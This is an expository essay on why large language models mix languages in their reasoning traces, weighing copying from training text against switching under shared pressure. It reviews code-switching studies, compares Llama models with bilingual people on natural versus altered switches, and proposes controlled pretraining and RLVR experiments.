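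A human-like pattern in a large language model explains little by itself, because the training text could have produced it whatever goes on inside the model. To count as an explanation, the likeness has to remain when the model has no examples of it to copy, and it should predict something researchers had not already observed.

### Models trained without mixed sentences

Some researchers have built models to meet the first of these conditions. Tsoukala, Broersma and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating Code-switching Using a Neural Network Model of Bilingual Sentence Production*, trained a network to produce Spanish and English sentences. They simulated balanced bilinguals who learned both languages early, Spanish speakers who learned English later, and English speakers who learned Spanish later. None of the training sentences mixed languages, but the network still produced mixed sentences.

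Tsoukala and colleagues' network is good evidence that language switching doesn't require training on examples of switching. The network is far simpler than a reasoning model, but that is partly an advantage, because the researchers knew exactly what it had been trained on and could rule out copying.

*Training a code-switching language model with monolingual data* (2019) reports the opposite result in an ordinary language model trained on English text and Mandarin text, with no sentences that mixed the two. When the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence in either language, it did not switch. It began to switch after they normalised the word vectors in its output layer and constrained them so that the vectors for the two languages overlapped more. The paper prints only two example sentences, so this demonstration does not measure how often either version switches.

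The two results are compatible if switching depends on a link between the vocabularies. A model of sentence production starts from a meaning, which it can express with a Spanish word or an English one. A language model trained on two separate collections of text has no such starting point, and can learn to predict English almost as if Mandarin did not exist. Shared pressure therefore requires a system that has two vocabularies and treats words from both as alternatives, as Qwen3-8B evidently did when English and Chinese words ranked highly in its translations into other languages.

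### English words in Chinese web pages

Large models have plenty of mixed-language text they could copy. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines two large collections of educational web pages that developers use for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Only 0.4% of the documents in the English collection mixed English and Chinese, compared with just over half of those in the Chinese collection.

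In both the web pages and QwQ-32B-Preview's answers, mixing is more than 100 times as common when the main language is Chinese than when it is English. The size of the ratio means little, because web pages and solutions differ in length and the model mixed languages in only three answers to English prompts. The direction is more informative. Copying predicts it, but so does shared pressure if the model does mathematics better in English, because the model would then gain more by switching out of Chinese than out of English.

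Wang, Li and colleagues also classified the mixed passages. In an annotation, the text gives a word or sentence in one language and repeats it in the other, usually in brackets. For example, an English page about the Spring Festival follows "Burning Firecrackers" with the Chinese in brackets. In a replacement, the text gives the meaning in only one language, as when an English exercise lists household objects in Chinese.

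In the Chinese collection, whole sentences in English made up about 3% of the mixed passages, and another 24% were unrelated material, such as nonsense or misidentified text. The rest were words or short phrases inside Chinese sentences, which more often replaced Chinese wording than annotated it. Short phrases are also the most common kind of switch that Li and colleagues found in QwQ-32B-Preview, so copying is consistent with the form of these switches as well.

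The specific words fit this explanation less well. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the large number of replacements to proper nouns, such as "Microsoft" and "CAR-T" (a cancer treatment), but "undefined" is an adjective with an ordinary Chinese equivalent. It would be useful to know how often Chinese pages about mathematics use the English word. If they rarely do, the model has learned from Chinese writers that English words can appear in Chinese text, but it has not learned from them to use "undefined" in particular.

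Copying from web pages also does not easily explain how often QwQ-32B-Preview switches languages. A habit copied from web pages should be strongest in a model trained only to predict text, but Qwen2.5-32B, the text-prediction model in the same family, mixed languages far less often. Later training must have raised the rate. If example traces that already mixed languages caused the increase, the model would still be copying, but from those traces instead of web pages.

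### A rule about word order

Copying makes a more specific prediction about grammar. In 1980, the linguist Shana Poplack proposed the equivalence constraint, which says that bilinguals switch only where the word order of the two languages matches. English puts "red" before "car", while Spanish puts "rojo" after "coche". The constraint rules out "a red coche" and "un coche red" because each has a switch between the noun and the adjective. It allows "I want un coche rojo" because the object follows the verb in both languages.

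Bilinguals do break this rule. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Code-Switching and Syntax*, point out that researchers have found counterexamples to every proposed model of code-switching. The rule is better treated as a strong tendency, which is still useful for comparing people with reasoning models.

Relative clauses would make a good test for Chinese and English because they follow the noun in English ("the point that lies on the y-axis") but come before it in Chinese. A model that follows the constraint should avoid switching between the noun and its clause. The phrase "positive y-axis", which QwQ-32B-Preview uses inside Chinese sentences, doesn't test this because adjectives come before nouns in both languages and the whole phrase is in English.

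Even if a model always followed the constraint, that wouldn't show that it had copied the pattern from mixed-language text. Once a trace contains "the point" in English, a Chinese relative clause is unlikely to follow, because Chinese puts relative clauses before the noun. A model that had learned each grammar separately could avoid the switch without training on any mixed text.

### Natural and altered switches

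A more general test is whether models can tell where bilinguals would switch. In *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) took sentences in which people had mixed languages and made an altered copy of each. One tweet reads "And I said maybe etwas leiser singen, sonst ruf ich die Polizei" ("And I said maybe sing a bit more quietly, or I'll call the police"). The altered version replaces "etwas" with "a little", which moves the switch slightly later. Both versions have the same meaning and the same number of switches.

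They created up to 1,000 such sentence pairs for each of 11 language pairs, mostly from tweets. Bilingual people then tried to pick out the original sentence. Language models were scored on whether they assigned the original a higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. The models were base models, so the results don't come from reasoning traces. The table shows five of the language pairs, with three of the Llama models in order of size.

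| Language pair | Bilingual people | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 79.4% | 62.9% | 68.3% | 74.8% |
| Spanish–English | 85.1% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| Indonesian–English | 86.1% | 63.7% | 72.8% | 79.7% |
| Turkish–German | 87.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% | 77.3% |
| Chinese–English | 79.6% | 66.2% | 71.1% | 67.7% |

In most language pairs, larger models more consistently gave the natural sentence a higher probability than the altered one. Linguists have long held that function words, such as pronouns and auxiliaries, are harder to switch than content words, such as nouns and verbs. In nine of the 11 language pairs, altering a function word changed the largest model's probabilities significantly more than altering a content word did.

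Processing errors in the test pairs make the small models' scores less impressive. Sterner and Teufel checked 100 of the German–English pairs by hand. Of those that really mixed languages, about a quarter contained an error that revealed which sentence had been altered. A system that spotted every such error and guessed on the rest would score about 62%, almost the same as the smallest Llama model. The largest model scored well above that, at 74.8%, so it has probably learned something about where people switch.

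A model may recognise natural switches without producing them, just as many people can tell a real Scottish accent from a bad imitation without speaking in one. To test whether reasoning models use this knowledge, researchers could alter the mixed sentences in reasoning traces in the same way and ask bilinguals which version looks natural. If bilinguals preferred the model's version about as often as the human originals, the model's switches would be human-like, at least in placement.

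The Chinese–English result is also evidence against copying in the languages where reasoning traces are best documented. Larger models did not do significantly better on this pair, and models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family also did poorly. Sterner and Teufel suggest that the different scripts may contribute, because the two languages share no tokens. The test sentences came from transcribed speech, so models might do better on written mathematics. But a model that can't reliably recognise where Chinese–English bilinguals switch is less likely to be reproducing their habits closely.

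### The same score from a different process

*Code-Switching and Syntax* used the same sentence pairs to test how much of the human pattern depends on grammar alone. Sterner and Teufel trained a small network on each word's part of speech, its grammatical links to other words, and its language, but not on the words themselves. With only about 2,700 parameters, the network scored 79.4% on German–English pairs, equal to the human average.

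The network had learned from 7,501 German–English pairs made in the same way, so it might have relied on flaws in how the researchers altered the sentences. To check this, they trained two larger text models on the same pairs. These scored only 62.3% and 64.5%, which makes that explanation less likely. Without further training, the network scored between 72% and 76% on the eight other language pairs taken from tweets. It did worse on transcribed speech, with 62.8% for Turkish–German and 66.7% for Chinese–English.

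So a network with no vocabulary, no listener and no difficulty retrieving words can match people's accuracy on this test. But it didn't choose the way people did. It was no more certain about pairs people agreed on than about pairs they disagreed on. The largest Llama model scored lower than the network, but its preferences were stronger on pairs where more people had chosen the original.

If bilingual people and reasoning models both switched language on 5% of technical terms, their overall rates would match even if they switched on entirely different terms. A term-by-term match, including the terms on which neither switches, would be better evidence.

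### Functions of switching in reasoning traces

Lin and Jurgens compared what language switches do in reasoning models and in people. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, describe the patterns of language mixing in traces from 15 reasoning models. A program grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers then organised the groups by hand, using earlier research on people and models. The resulting taxonomy has three dimensions: function (what a switch is for), form (its size, direction and place in the reasoning) and coherence (whether the result is fluent and uses the right words).

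The taxonomy lists four functions. In its trace, a model may translate foreign text to work out what it means, use another language to clarify an ambiguous word, add a translation in brackets, or keep a word from the prompt untranslated. Lin and Jurgens note that people also switch to quote something in its original language, to provide context, and to repeat a phrase for emphasis or clarity.

*Let's Think 一步一步* ("step by step"), an earlier workshop version of the study by Lin and Jurgens, gives an example that uses three languages. The prompt, in Arabic, is about a young woman whose family depends on her financially and who has been offered a job in another city. The model reasons in Chinese, quotes an Arabic phrase about her career and explains it in Chinese. It then answers in English, following a format in the prompt. Lin and Jurgens classify the function of the switch as translation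 and interpretation.

*Let's Think 一步一步* concludes that models and people "partially align", which seems fair. The functions they share mostly involve handling text. The taxonomy has no category for social uses such as expressing an identity or saving face, as one would expect, since reasoning traces have no listener.

The method may also have made the match look closer than it is. The researchers instructed Gemini to analyse the "code-switching strategies" in each trace, which assumes that the switches are strategic. They then used the literature on human code-switching to organise the results. A human evaluator checked 100 examples and found Gemini's descriptions plausible 85% of the time, but a plausible description may still be wrong about why the model switched.

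The four functions also fit some of the best-known switches poorly. They are mostly ways of dealing with existing words, often from the prompt. When QwQ-32B-Preview writes "undefined" in a Chinese solution to a Chinese problem, it has nothing to translate, clarify or quote. The form dimension describes this case better because it has separate categories for technical terms, self-correction, and phrases like "wait" and "hmm". Researchers could apply those categories to recordings of bilinguals solving problems alone, and compare how often bilinguals and models switch language in each.

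Bracketed translations are a more likely case of copying. They are common in the web pages that Wang, Li and colleagues examined, where writers use them to help readers. A reasoning trace has no reader who needs this help, so the model may have copied the pattern from text like those pages.

### Arabic prompts and Chinese reasoning

Another way to test whether models copy people is to look at which languages they mix. People mostly mix languages used in the same community. For example, many Hindi speakers in India also speak English, and Arabic speakers in Morocco often know French. A model that copied these speakers should mix Hindi with English, and Arabic with English or French.

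Lin and Jurgens's Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts don't fit this, because they tended to produce traces dominated by Chinese, which is unrelated to all three languages. Thai is the least surprising, since it resembles Chinese in some ways and Thailand has a large population of Chinese descent, but neither reason applies to Arabic. Lin and Jurgens note that earlier research had found models more likely to switch between similar languages, so the evidence is mixed.

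A model is unlikely to have learned to combine Arabic and Chinese from bilingual writers, who must be rare on the web. The models' own abilities explain the combination better. Lin and Jurgens list English and Chinese as the only supported languages for nine of the 15 models, so those are the two languages in which such a model is likely to reason well when it leaves Arabic. Shared pressure predicts this kind of switch, which resembles a person falling back on a stronger language.

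Arabic prompts led to Chinese, while most other prompt languages led to English. Part of the reason may be that different languages went to different models. The collection has about 7,000 traces, with roughly 50 for each combination of model, language and question set, which makes about 140 combinations. But 15 models and 18 languages would make 270 pairs, even with only one question set. About 130 or more of those pairs must be missing, so comparing Arabic with French may partly mean comparing different models.

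The questions varied too. For example, Lin and Jurgens generated traces for one set of moral dilemmas with only two of the models. Giving a single model the same questions in Arabic and French would show whether the prompt language itself makes the difference.

Even if the models didn't copy human writers, some could have copied another model. Six of the 15 are smaller models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek-R1 answered some Arabic questions in Chinese and those traces were in the training examples, the smaller models could have learned that pairing. Such copying would produce language pairings that no human community uses.

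### Separating the languages and then applying RLVR

The cleanest way to distinguish the three sources is to control a model's training data. Researchers would pretrain a model on Chinese text and English text, with no passages that mix the two, then train it with RLVR on mathematics problems in Chinese. They would have to skip the usual stage of training on example traces, which might contain switches. If the model still began to insert English, it could not have learned to switch by imitating examples.

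The filtering would have to be strict. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on English paired with French, German or Spanish, with and without mixed documents. Their program estimated the language of each sentence and set aside documents with a substantial share of both languages. By their formula, a document would pass the filter if less than about 2% of it counted as the other language. A long French page with an occasional English word could easily pass, and single-word switches are the kind that matter here. Chinese and English would be easier to separate, because a program can search for characters from the other script, as long as it ignores mathematical notation.

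Removing mixed text could spoil the experiment because it also makes translation worse. Mixed documents made up only about 2% of the text that Shao and colleagues used, but without them the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. One model translated "his kids and his wife" into German as "his family and his wife". Scores on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by 4% at most. The models apparently still represented the meaning of whole sentences in similar ways across languages, but had lost some links between individual words.

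A model without those links might not switch even under strong pressure, because it wouldn't treat the English and Chinese words as alternatives. The 2019 language model that failed to switch may have had this problem. So if a model trained on separated languages never switched, that wouldn't prove that switching is copied.

Shao and colleagues also trained a model with only the parallel documents put back. These documents give the same content in both languages, such as a flat advertised in French and then in English. This restored the translation score to 20.2, whereas putting back only the documents that mixed languages without translating raised it to 12.4. These results suggest that parallel text can teach a model which words correspond while providing few examples of switching inside a sentence.

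The experiment would need three versions of the model, all with the same RLVR training. The predictions cover only switches within sentences, because a model could learn from parallel documents to change language between paragraphs.

| Pretraining text | If models copy switches | If models switch under shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate languages only | Almost no switches | Few switches, because the words are poorly linked |
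| Separate languages and parallel documents | Almost no switches | Switches wherever English has an advantage |
| Separate languages and mixed documents | Switches like those in the documents | Fewer switches than with parallel documents |

The second row is the most informative, because copying and shared pressure predict clearly different results there. To test whether the resemblance comes from loose description, researchers would also record Chinese–English bilinguals solving the same problems alone. Suppose the model with parallel documents switched often, and both it and the people switched more on hard problems. If the people switched at terms they had learned in English, while the model switched at the start of each new attempt, the word "difficulty" would be describing two different triggers.

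RLVR can only reinforce correct answers that a model sometimes produces on its own, and a model of 1.35 billion parameters may almost never solve a MATH500 problem after pretraining alone. Simple word problems would be a more realistic start, though they might create too little pressure to switch languages.

### A smaller test of copying

Researchers could test copying more cheaply with models like those in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, by Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), who trained small text-prediction models on English and Dutch or on English and Chinese. The baseline models' training text had no artificial mixing. For the other models, a program replaced about 10% of the words with dictionary translations. In some versions it chose words at random, and in others it chose only nouns, verbs and adjectives.

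Huang and colleagues tested whether training on mixed text helps a model connect its languages. It did for English and Dutch. Given an English sentence, the baseline picked the Dutch translation from 1,000 candidates 13.9% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the best model trained on mixed text. For English and Chinese, accuracy fell from 5.6% to below 3%, and the models' knowledge of Chinese grammar got worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the distance between the languages and errors in the automatically built dictionary may both have contributed.

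These results don't show whether the models switch when they write, but that would be easy to check by having them continue ordinary sentences. If switching comes from copying, models trained on random replacements should switch at all kinds of words, and the others should switch mainly at nouns, verbs and adjectives. If the baseline models also switched, that would favour shared pressure, provided their training text contained no natural mixing.

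Some versions were also trained on most of their mixed text early and on none in the last quarter of training. If those versions still switched as often as the ones trained on mixed text throughout, switching copied from training text can persist through a long stretch of unmixed text. A switch in a large reasoning model could then come from text it was trained on long before RLVR began.
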